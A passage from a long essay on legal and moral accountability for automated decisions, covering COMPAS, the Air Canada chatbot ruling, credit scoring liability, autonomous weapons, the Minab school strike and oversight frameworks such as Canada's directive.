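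A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much for a particular defendant, so it is hard to see how a careful judge should use them. Loomis had no right to the kind of explanation that an Austrian phone customer can now demand, although he stood to lose years of freedom rather than a phone contract. The court kept a human responsible for the sentence, as PoKempner would want, but that did little to help Loomis find out whether the score was right.

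A small claims tribunal in British Columbia had an easier task in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could book a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. According to another page on the site, he couldn't claim it afterwards, and the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

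Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but its reasoning is sound and avoids most of the philosophical puzzle about responsibility gaps. Air Canada chose to use a machine to answer customers' questions, so it had to compensate a customer who was misled, whether or not anyone at the airline had foreseen that answer. It also helped that Moffatt had a screenshot, knew exactly what he had lost and could bring the case cheaply.

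### Who pays for one refused loan?

Most people who receive an automated refusal have none of these advantages. Suppose Ana asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's software has mixed up her records with those of another Ana who never repaid a debt, and gives her a very low score. A bank employee looks at the score for 20 seconds and refuses the loan. Ana borrows elsewhere and pays €900 more in interest.

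| Where or under which law | What Ana can get | From whom | Money for Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An explanation, a correction and compensation for a breach | The agency, and perhaps the bank | Yes, if she proves her loss |
| EU AI Act, once in force | An explanation of the score's part in the refusal | The bank | No |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because her loss is purely financial | Nobody | No |
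| Britain | Information and a chance to contest the decision if it counts as automated, and compensation for a breach | The lender or the agency | Yes, if she proves her loss |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Damages if the refusal was discriminatory | The developer and the lender, by share of fault | Not for a simple mix-up |

In the EU, Ana's best claim is against the credit agency. It used inaccurate data about her. If the bank also relied strongly on the score, the score itself counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and the agency would need one of the three exceptions. It has no contract with Ana and probably never asked for her consent, so it would have to find a law that authorises its scoring.

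The bank may argue that its employee made the final decision. Its records would show how long she spent on the file and how often she and her colleagues overrode low scores. If they almost never did, the argument could count against the agency without clearing the bank, since Ana can claim from both if both broke the rules.

The company that wrote the matching software may never appear in the case, because Ana has no contract with it and it may not have handled her data itself. If the agency pays Ana €900, it can ask the developer to reimburse it, but the licence may limit the developer's liability to a small sum or exclude it. This is the transfer of liability that the Joint Committee objected to. It gives the developer little reason to fix the program, though Ana may still be paid.

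Ana will most likely bear the loss herself. She may never learn that the score was wrong, and a lawyer could cost more than the €900 she would recover. But if the software made the same mistake about 10,000 people, their losses would total €9 million, enough to interest a consumer organisation or a firm that funds lawsuits. EU countries must now let approved organisations bring such cases for consumers, although somebody still has to discover that the 10,000 refusals had the same cause.

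## Is it wrong to be judged by a machine, even an accurate one?

Ana complains that the credit agency got her records wrong, and most of the law on automated decisions deals with such mistakes. PoKempner's last objection would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. In her essay for Human Rights Watch, she writes that truly hearing an accused person, with compassion and experience of human life, is as essential to a fair judgment as calculating risk. On this view, a judge who leaves the decision to an algorithm wrongs the defendant even when the algorithm is right. PoKempner calls this an offence to dignity, the worth every person has by being human.

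In a hypothetical city, judges wrongly jail 60 of every 1,000 defendants awaiting trial. An algorithm would wrongly jail 30, with no more crime and no worse treatment of any group. The New York bail study suggests that this is plausible, though nobody has shown it in a working court. Anyone who still prefers the judges has to say what they give defendants that justifies 30 more wrongful detentions. It might be a hearing, an explanation, a judge who could one day be a defendant too, or a person who takes responsibility for the result.

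### Being heard

The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron, a philosopher of law, adds that such procedures show respect because they treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

Suppose two women get bail after each missed a court date because her son was in hospital. One explained this to a judge. The other was never asked about her son, and learned of her release from a text message. The second woman is also free, but the court treated her as a list of facts.

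Whether a machine could do better depends on what it means to hear someone. A language model that reads her explanation might qualify if being heard means that the explanation can change the result. Greater accuracy is no substitute, though, if being heard requires another person who understands what it is like to sit beside a sick child. Human officials often don't offer that understanding either. Israel's parole boards spent about six minutes on each case, and many benefits officers decide from a form without meeting anybody.

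Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether ordinary people see any point in a hearing before a machine. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read a story about a man seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. In the machine's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. The stories presented both the human and the machine as highly competent.

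Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and scored algorithms 0.47 points lower than human decision-makers. The gap was not reliably larger for the manslaughter sentence, which calls for moral judgment, than for the camera.

The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people, and found a gap of 0.58. The average ratings were:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
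| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing made both the judge and the algorithm seem fairer, so people saw some value in a hearing even before a machine. But a judge who gave no hearing still scored higher than an algorithm that gave one. Fairness ratings rose by about 0.3 points when John could understand the decision. An algorithm that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a judge who offered neither.

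The researchers also asked participants what they thought of the decision-maker. Beliefs about its accuracy statistically accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. Most of the explained gap came from doubts about the machine's competence, which a good record might reduce. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers measured these beliefs without varying them and relied on assumptions they could not test.

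None of the participants was facing jail, and people can be mistaken about what is fair. Their opinions still matter to a court, because research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair.

### Being given reasons

A person who loses their freedom should be able to learn why and dispute it. Eric Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed the facts about him, and critics of algorithms often treat that kind of secrecy as a problem specific to machines.

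Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard that they don't apply to humans, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. The evidence on judges supports them. Israel's parole judges, for example, did not know that a prisoner's place in the queue might affect the ruling.

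Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If a hospital's surgeons never washed their hands, it would still make sense to demand that a new surgical robot be clean. Some transparency is also easy to provide for machines. A county can publish the nine facts used in the Public Safety Assessment and how many points each is worth, but no judge could write down everything that influences a ruling.

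In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Scale is a simple reason to agree with them, since a hidden fault in a statewide score affects everyone arrested in the state, many more people than a single judge's hidden quirk does.

But even a fully transparent algorithm may not give a defendant a justification for being jailed. "You threatened a witness" is a justification, which the defendant can deny and an appeal court can test. "You would have been released if you were three years older" may describe the calculation accurately, but it does not explain why a 22-year-old deserves to be jailed. A judge who jails someone for being young and therefore risky owes the same explanation. The objection is therefore to jailing people because of what similar people have done, whether a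 judge or an algorithm makes the prediction.

### A judge who could be a defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a driver today could be on trial next year, which makes the verdict a form of self-rule. A machine will never stand trial, so its verdicts would not be role-reversible.

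This argument is meant to protect some areas of human judgment even if machines make fewer mistakes and do better by every other measure of results.

The role-reversibility argument fits juries much better than it fits most officials. An American immigration judge will never need asylum in the United States, and few senior civil servants expect to claim unemployment benefit. One could also reply that role-reversibility is valuable because people make gentler rules when they may have to live under them. A government could get some of that benefit by using its software on its own officials. Robodebt, for example, might have ended sooner if Australian ministers had received a debt notice whenever their own income varied.

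In the later article *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect the idea to mercy, which they think is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. One way to understand this is that a program written to shorten single parents' sentences would only be applying another rule, whereas a merciful judge knows that the rule allows the full sentence and chooses not to impose it.

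Human mercy is also uneven. Virginia's judges, for example, showed more mercy to white defendants than to black defendants with the same high risk scores. Someone who expects less mercy than others may reasonably prefer the rule.

### Someone who owns the decision

PoKempner objects most to absolving the judge of responsibility. When a judge signs an order, the prisoner can at least name the person who took away their freedom. That person may have to defend the order on appeal and live with having made it.

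A signature does not guarantee this. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use AI in appeals over unemployment benefits, which aimed to cut ruling time from three hours to five minutes. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee who agreed with the recommendation would sign it. If the referee disagreed, they would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

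Nobody can study a long transcript in five minutes, and under this plan only disagreement leads to an investigation. A losing claimant would have the name of a referee who might know very little about the case. The official who set the five-minute target would have had more influence on the ruling but would not be named in it.

The public may see decisions that people and algorithms make together as no less fair than purely human ones. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the procedure seemed as fair as a purely human one, even if the review was minimal. Human review fully closed the gap in perceived fairness among white and conservative participants, but only partly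 among black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people saw mixed decisions much as they saw human ones and rated decisions by AI alone as less fair.

The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A government that cares only about appearances could satisfy most people with a reviewer who barely looks at the file. These experiments are good evidence that people want a human involved, but they also show that people's sense of fairness is a poor test of whether that human has taken any responsibility.

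### Is there a right to a human decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to creating such a right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible justifications for one:

- People might decide more accurately overall.
- Individuals have an interest in taking part and offering their own reasons.
- Machines might give too little individual attention, or fail to give reasoned judgments.
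- Automation might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right. He also doubts that the line between human and machine decisions is very sharp. People choose what a program predicts and what data it learns from, so both kinds of decision involve people, though at different stages.

He argues instead that officials should not use machines when there is no good measurable outcome to predict, or when the decision requires a moral judgment. In other cases, he thinks people should have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". They could enforce this right in court, and it would cover due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decision-makers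 may fade.

Preferring human judgment can lead to worse results, as one of Huq's examples shows. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes. People made the decisions instead and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. In another example, an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case is a good argument for making a person available when something goes wrong, but not for having people carry out every check.

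Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human judgment do not by themselves justify using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are right to warn against assuming that any machine will be an improvement. In the imaginary city, however, the algorithm has already proved better at the task, so the objection has to rest on the moral considerations alone.

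Those considerations must include the 30 extra people the judges would wrongly jail. They may lose their jobs and homes, and guards may strip-search them. An avoidable wrongful detention harms dignity at least as clearly as an automated release does. It would be hard to tell one of these prisoners that the city could have avoided jailing her but let judges decide because it respected her dignity.

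The case for using an accurate algorithm seems stronger than the objection when the decision is about bail, provided that defendants can still put their side to a person with the power to act on it. Sentencing is different because a sentence condemns someone, on behalf of the community, for what they did, and a program can calculate a number of years without blaming anybody. Huq's exception for moral judgments supports this distinction. PoKempner's objection is therefore much stronger for the prison sentences she has in mind than for a loan or a bail decision.

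Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is harsher about the right Europe already has, concluding that it has failed on all counts, including accuracy and dignity. He wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency, because humans in the loop can no longer do so alone.

### The decision to kill

PoKempner's essay also mentions autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. She imagines telling the victims of a massacre by such a weapon that the massacre was "a product design problem, not a war crime".

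Human Rights Watch had made the full argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic:

1. A war crime requires a guilty mind. A weapon has none, and no court can punish it.
2. A commander who uses the weapon in order to kill civilians is guilty, as with any other weapon. One who uses it in good faith is usually not guilty of an attack that nobody foresaw.
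3. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But a machine cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, and the commander may have no chance to stop it.
4. Victims would struggle to sue. The American military and its contractors have wide immunity, and proving a defect in complex software from another country is expensive.
5. Often, therefore, nobody would be accountable, which would leave victims without justice and do little to deter the next attack.

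The third step can be challenged with the same reply that philosophers made to Matthias. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded town can foresee the kind of harm it may do, if not the particular victims, and the law could treat that decision as reckless. The argument also concerns only individuals, and international law still holds a state responsible for what its forces do, whichever weapon they use.

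In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the organisation extended its case to policing and border control. It argued that autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and a remedy, as well as the principle of non-discrimination. It also argued that they violate human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life and reduces the people it targets to data.

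The American roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposite view in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), arguing that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the evidence is clear. It does not act from fear or revenge, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect.

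If an autonomous weapon really killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, more civilians would die if it were banned, and they have dignity too. But Arkin was describing only what such machines might achieve. Some of the benefits also do not require autonomy, since the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is in no danger either and can wait just as long before firing.

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack if it would break the rules, which could be the basis for a compromise. An army could let the governor veto human orders without letting any machine choose whom to kill. That would provide some of the protection Arkin hopes for, and Human Rights Watch's objections would be much weaker against it.

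Governments are only beginning to write common rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting an international agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. The countries will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

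The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries objected even to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

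### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that put the number of children killed at 123 or more. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

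The intelligence failure is the clearest part of the story. A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says the United States had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change by 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

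The role of software is less certain. Officials told reporters that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

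The headline "Pentagon Blames AI" overstates what the officials said. They also blamed bad intelligence, old images and staff cuts. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry they described, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven failed at a task it was built for or whether staff assumed it did something it was never meant to do.

Human approval is the least documented part. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is plausible, but it is an opinion, and it does not show what the person saw or how long they had to check it.

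If Petraeus is right, a rule requiring a human to approve every attack would not have saved the school. Someone may have approved a target that the main database still described as military. The analysts who knew otherwise were not part of the decision. Staff expected the software to catch old information, and the company says this was not its job. Everyone could think checking was somebody else's task, which is the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described.

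The laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. That duty applies to the people who plan an attack as well as to the person who approves it. So even if no person gave the final order, an investigator could ask who had the job of checking old entries against recent images, who cut the staff, and who decided that Maven's recommendations needed no separate check.

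It has been harder to get anyone to give the answers in public. According to 凤凰网, some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but by late September the government had still not admitted it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. In a separate investigation that began in March, investigators had interviewed service members involved. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted to see that investigation's findings.

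Having a person make the final decision is useful because investigators can question them, but a government can still keep the answers secret. By late October the inquiry was still secret, and the families in Minab had no official account of whether their children's deaths resulted from a war crime, a design problem or both.

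## When is an automated decision defensible?

A person's approval would not have made the strike on Minab defensible, and in civilian offices human reviewers often fail to correct the software they oversee. Scholars and public bodies have proposed conditions other than human review for letting software make or advise on decisions about people. The proposals differ mostly over who must prove what, and whether they must prove it before the software affects anyone.

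### Looking for faults before claimants do

Due process is the constitutional guarantee that American governments will not take away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure, which normally means telling them why and hearing their side. In *Technological Due Process*, the American legal scholar Citron (2008) argued that automation weakens both protections. People get too little notice to prepare an answer, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Programmers also change the rules when they turn them into code, in ways that neither the public nor the courts can review. Robodebt's income averaging later did something similar on a huge scale.

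American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the cost to the government, a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Citron thinks this test works badly for software. Suppose a program wrongly refuses one claimant $500, and finding out what the program is doing costs $200,000. A court would be unlikely to order an investigation that costs 400 times the amount at stake. If the same fault denies 5,000 people $500 each, finding it would save them $2.5 million, but a court hearing one case may never learn of the others.

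She proposed partly replacing the adversarial procedure, in which the claimant has to find the fault, with an inquisitorial one, in which officials look for faults themselves. This would move much of the burden of proof from the claimant to the agency.

Citron also thinks that software should apply rules but not standards. A program can apply a rule such as "income below €1,200 a month", but a standard such as "unable to work" needs a person's judgement. In 2008 a program could do very little with a phrase like that, whereas a language model can now read the medical file and write a plausible opinion. The distinction still matters, because it is much easier to check whether software has compared two numbers correctly than whether it was right about someone's ability to work.

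### Proof before use

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes requiring an agency to justify a high-stakes system in a written report before using it.

1. Is it appropriate to use the algorithm at all? Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, Green would ban however accurate they were. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed open and rigorous tests, software can do most of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.
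2. Can staff oversee it? Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the system on the officials who will use it. After adoption, the agency would keep records of overrides and check them for racial disparities.

The agency would then publish the report and could not use the system until the public, or a body accountable to the public, approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, and its city council makes the decision. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they had responded.

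Green's procedure would probably have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to publish its averaging method and show that it worked. But the procedure applies only to software, so an agency whose officers wrongly refuse one claim in five could let them continue without writing a report. Green says that agencies that reject an algorithm need not keep the old system, though the proposal does not require them to improve it.

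Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups. Voters may be happy with harsh checks on asylum seekers or people on benefits, so these groups have to rely mostly on the outright bans for protection.

### Seven objections to predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a narrower class of systems. These use machine learning to predict something about an individual's future, and somebody then decides about that person on the basis of the prediction. In 387 reports, articles and web pages they found 47 possible examples, and they studied eight closely, including COMPAS and the child protection score in Allegheny County. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

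1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting higher bail because of a high risk score, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.
2. Developers often predict a poor substitute for what matters, as with the hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness.
3. The people in the training data differ from those the system judges. In some places that used the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people.
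4. People's futures are hard to predict. The medical software company Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A later study found 0.63.
5. Technical fixes cannot remove the unfairness between groups, because a system that is fair by a statistical measure can still prolong an old inequality.
6. A real chance to contest decisions takes staff time, which eats into the savings that made the system attractive.
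7. People change their behaviour to suit the score. One proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their health, since those whose kidneys failed younger were more likely to get a transplant.

The 2023 draft of *Against Predictive Optimization* called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden of justifying them on developers and the bodies that use their products. They would have to answer 27 questions before going ahead, and critics would no longer have to prove harm each time. The abstract of the published version (2024) argues that these systems "fail on [their] own terms", meaning that they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their makers promise.

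The randomised child protection trial is evidence against making that charge so general. Most of the seven objections probably apply to the score used in that trial, yet the score still seems to have helped. Wang and colleagues concede that their case is weaker when a program picks out only the most extreme cases, such as the riskiest 1 per cent of patients awaiting a hip replacement. This fits the New York bail research, which found that judges made their clearest mistakes with the riskiest and safest defendants.

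Wang and colleagues are more persuasive about the alternatives to prediction. A college that cannot tell which qualified applicants will do best could draw lots among them, though they doubt that lotteries would suit bail decisions. Governments can also use broad categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States put health workers and older people first. A formula that ranked everybody by their risk of death might have saved more lives, but people could understand the categories, plan around them and argue about who deserved to be in them.

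### A moratorium and three tests

In September 2021 the UN human rights office, then led by Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. It also called for a on any AI systems that could not be used in line with human rights law. Because a moratorium delays the system, the seller or the government that wants it has a reason to produce evidence that the safeguards are adequate. The call does not bind any state, and it leaves much of what counts as "adequate" undecided. Like Green's procedure, a moratorium leaves existing human decisions in place, however good or bad they are.

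Crick, chief scientific adviser to the British department that now includes the Government Digital Service, wrote in a personal capacity in October 2026 that human involvement should meet three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. Without all three, he warns, a human in the loop can hide that the machine is really deciding. He asks whether the reviewer has the right information and enough time, and whether both the system and the organisation's rules allow them to intervene. He also asks whether the person affected knows that AI played a part, understands enough to challenge the decision and has somewhere effective to take the challenge. Anyone who claims that oversight is meaningful should have evidence for it.

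These questions are easier to answer than the 27 in the longer list, and an inspector with the office's records could check most of them in an afternoon. But the answers do not show whether the decisions are good. A well-informed reviewer with full authority may still make an algorithm's decisions worse, as most of the bail judges in one American city did.

### Better than what?

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, set out how to compare software with the officials who make the decisions now. They would first check four preconditions:

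- The agency has the money, staff and computing power to build the system and look after it.
- It can state its goal with mathematical precision, including how much accuracy it would give up for fairness.
- It has enough relevant data.
- The data fit the people whom the system will judge.

If these conditions are roughly met, officials should compare how well the task gets done, how the people directly affected fare, and what happens to everyone else. How much an error matters depends on the task. The post office might accept a few more missorted letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but nobody should accept more safety errors on an oil rig to save money.

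Coglianese and Lai also apply the *Mathews* test, and conclude that an automated system would pass "quite easily" if it made fewer errors and ran more efficiently. Citron distrusts the test because somebody has to discover the errors first. Both can be right, because the test works well for an agency that has good figures for all its cases but poorly for a claimant who has only a refusal letter.

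Solove and Matsumi call this general line of argument "far too optimistic", and some of the evidence for it deserves that criticism. Coglianese and Lai illustrate human error with the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the failed American invasion of Cuba in 1961, but concede that AI might not have prevented either. Their practical advice is better, because it requires making the comparison.

To compare people and software fairly, researchers must give both the same cases and allow for outcomes nobody can see. They should count false positives and false negatives separately, and do so for each group of people. If staff will make the final decision, researchers should measure the results of staff using the software.

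The comparison must also include what happens after a mistake. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 400 of 10,000 claims, and appeals correct three-quarters of those, leaving 100 people with a wrong decision. New software wrongly refuses only 200, but its letters give so little explanation that appeals correct just a quarter of them. That leaves 150 people with a wrong decision, more than under the officers, even though the software made half as many mistakes.

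Coglianese and Lai suggest running the software alongside officials for a while, so that both handle the same cases. They also advise testing it again soon after the change, before the experienced staff leave. Once those staff have gone, the agency may have nothing to compare the software with and nobody to take over if it fails.

Their approach puts the burden of proof on administrators but relies on them to accept it. They expect people who claim that an algorithm discriminated against them to face an "uphill climb" in American courts. An agency that skipped the comparison might therefore never be held accountable, and some agencies will ignore even clear warnings, as Robodebt's managers did.

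### What German and Canadian law require

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, makes a distinction similar to Citron's. Software may issue an official decision entirely on its own only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgement. An official has discretion if the law says that a city "may" close a noisy bar, and an examiner marking an essay has room for judgement. A fee that depends only on the size of a car's engine involves neither. Tax and social security have their own rules. A social security office, for instance, may automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

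Limiting full automation to decisions that involve no discretion is easy to defend, because the law already determines the answer and the software only has to find it. The section also requires the government to get legal authority first, a step the Australian cabinet skipped in 2015. But it does not set a standard for accuracy, and it covers only full automation. If an official signs each decision, a city can use a badly tested risk score for the discretionary cases that software may not decide alone.

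Canada's federal rules reach further. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments have duties even when software only assists an official. As the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains, a system is covered if it "makes or supports" a decision. The senior official in charge of the programme must assess the system before use and publish the result. The assessment puts the system on one of four levels, and the duties rise with the level. The 2023 version set them out like this:

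| Level | Usual effect of a decision | Who may decide | Expert review | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | Software | None | None |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | Software | At least one expert | None |
| III | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | Permanent | A person | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

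At every level, the department must test for unfair results, monitor the system and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must also keep the right to inspect a vendor's software. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials.

Departments work out the level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about precautions carry up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum means Level I, up to 50 per cent Level II, and up to 75 per cent Level III.

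Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53 per cent, which puts it on Level III. If it scores 61 points for precautions (79 per cent), it stays on Level III, and a person must make the final decision. If it scores 62 points (81 per cent), its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts it on Level II, where software may decide alone. One extra point for consultation or record-keeping removes the requirement for a human to make the final decision, although the system's effect on people is the same.

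The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, a department that has never looked into a danger can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has looked and found it. For these questions, departments should instead choose the highest-scoring option when they don't know the answer.

The Government of Canada's *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* reports that a machine-learning tool for employment insurance scored 30 points. This put it on Level I, so the department did not have to get an expert review or tell claimants about it. The tool sorts cases so that officers can start with the most important ones, and the government says staff also check random cases by hand. The sorting may be harmless, but a claimant whom the tool ranks low may wait longer for money without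 knowing why.

### Five things that matter in every test

The proposals and rules depend on the same few facts about a decision, including whether a correct answer exists. Without one, nobody can count errors, so an agency cannot give Green the proof he wants or complete the comparison with its officers. Germany's ban on automating discretion is a rough legal substitute for asking whether a correct answer exists, because discretion means the law accepts more than one answer.

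It also matters whether the decision gives something or takes it away. Wang and colleagues think that imposing a burden needs a better justification than handing out an opportunity, especially if the person cannot go elsewhere. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software can apply to another employer, but a defendant cannot choose another court. The distinction is less clear when a family already depends on a payment. It may be more useful to ask what people have to live on while they dispute a mistake.

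Canada's levels depend heavily on whether errors can be reversed, but someone has to find an error before it can be reversed. An auditor can find a payment to the wrong person, whereas people who never learned that they qualified for a payment won't complain, so the failure to pay them may never be discovered.

People can help find mistakes if the agency gives them reasons they can check, such as the income figure it used. Someone must also be able to act on what they find. Canada names an official responsible for each system, who can be asked to explain a bad result. Without a named official, a department and its software supplier can keep referring a complaint to each other, leaving the claimant with nobody to ask.

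### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the tests give different results. In the first, a city pays a €300 heating grant to every household whose tax record shows an income below €15,000. The software can award the grant but not refuse it, and anyone who isn't awarded one automatically can apply to an officer. In the second, a benefits agency's machine-learning software looks for fraud and stops payment on every claim it flags. In the third, a judge sees a score for the risk of reoffending before setting the length of a prison sentence.

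| Test or rule | Who must prove the case | Heating grant | Fraud flag | Sentencing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citron | Mostly the agency | Yes, if the code matches the rule | Only with proper notice and a hearing | A person must decide |
| Green | The agency, before use | Yes, after public approval | Only with evidence and public approval | Only as advice, if research shows a benefit |
| Wang and colleagues | Developer and user | Not covered | Not strictly covered | No, unless they answer the objections |
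| UN human rights office | Whoever wants to sell or use it | Probably yes | Not until safeguards exist | Not until safeguards exist |
| Coglianese and Lai | The agency | Yes, if better than officers | Yes, if better than officers | As advice, if the goal is precise |
| Germany | Parliament must allow it | Yes, if a law permits it | Not by software alone, in most cases | Courts not covered |
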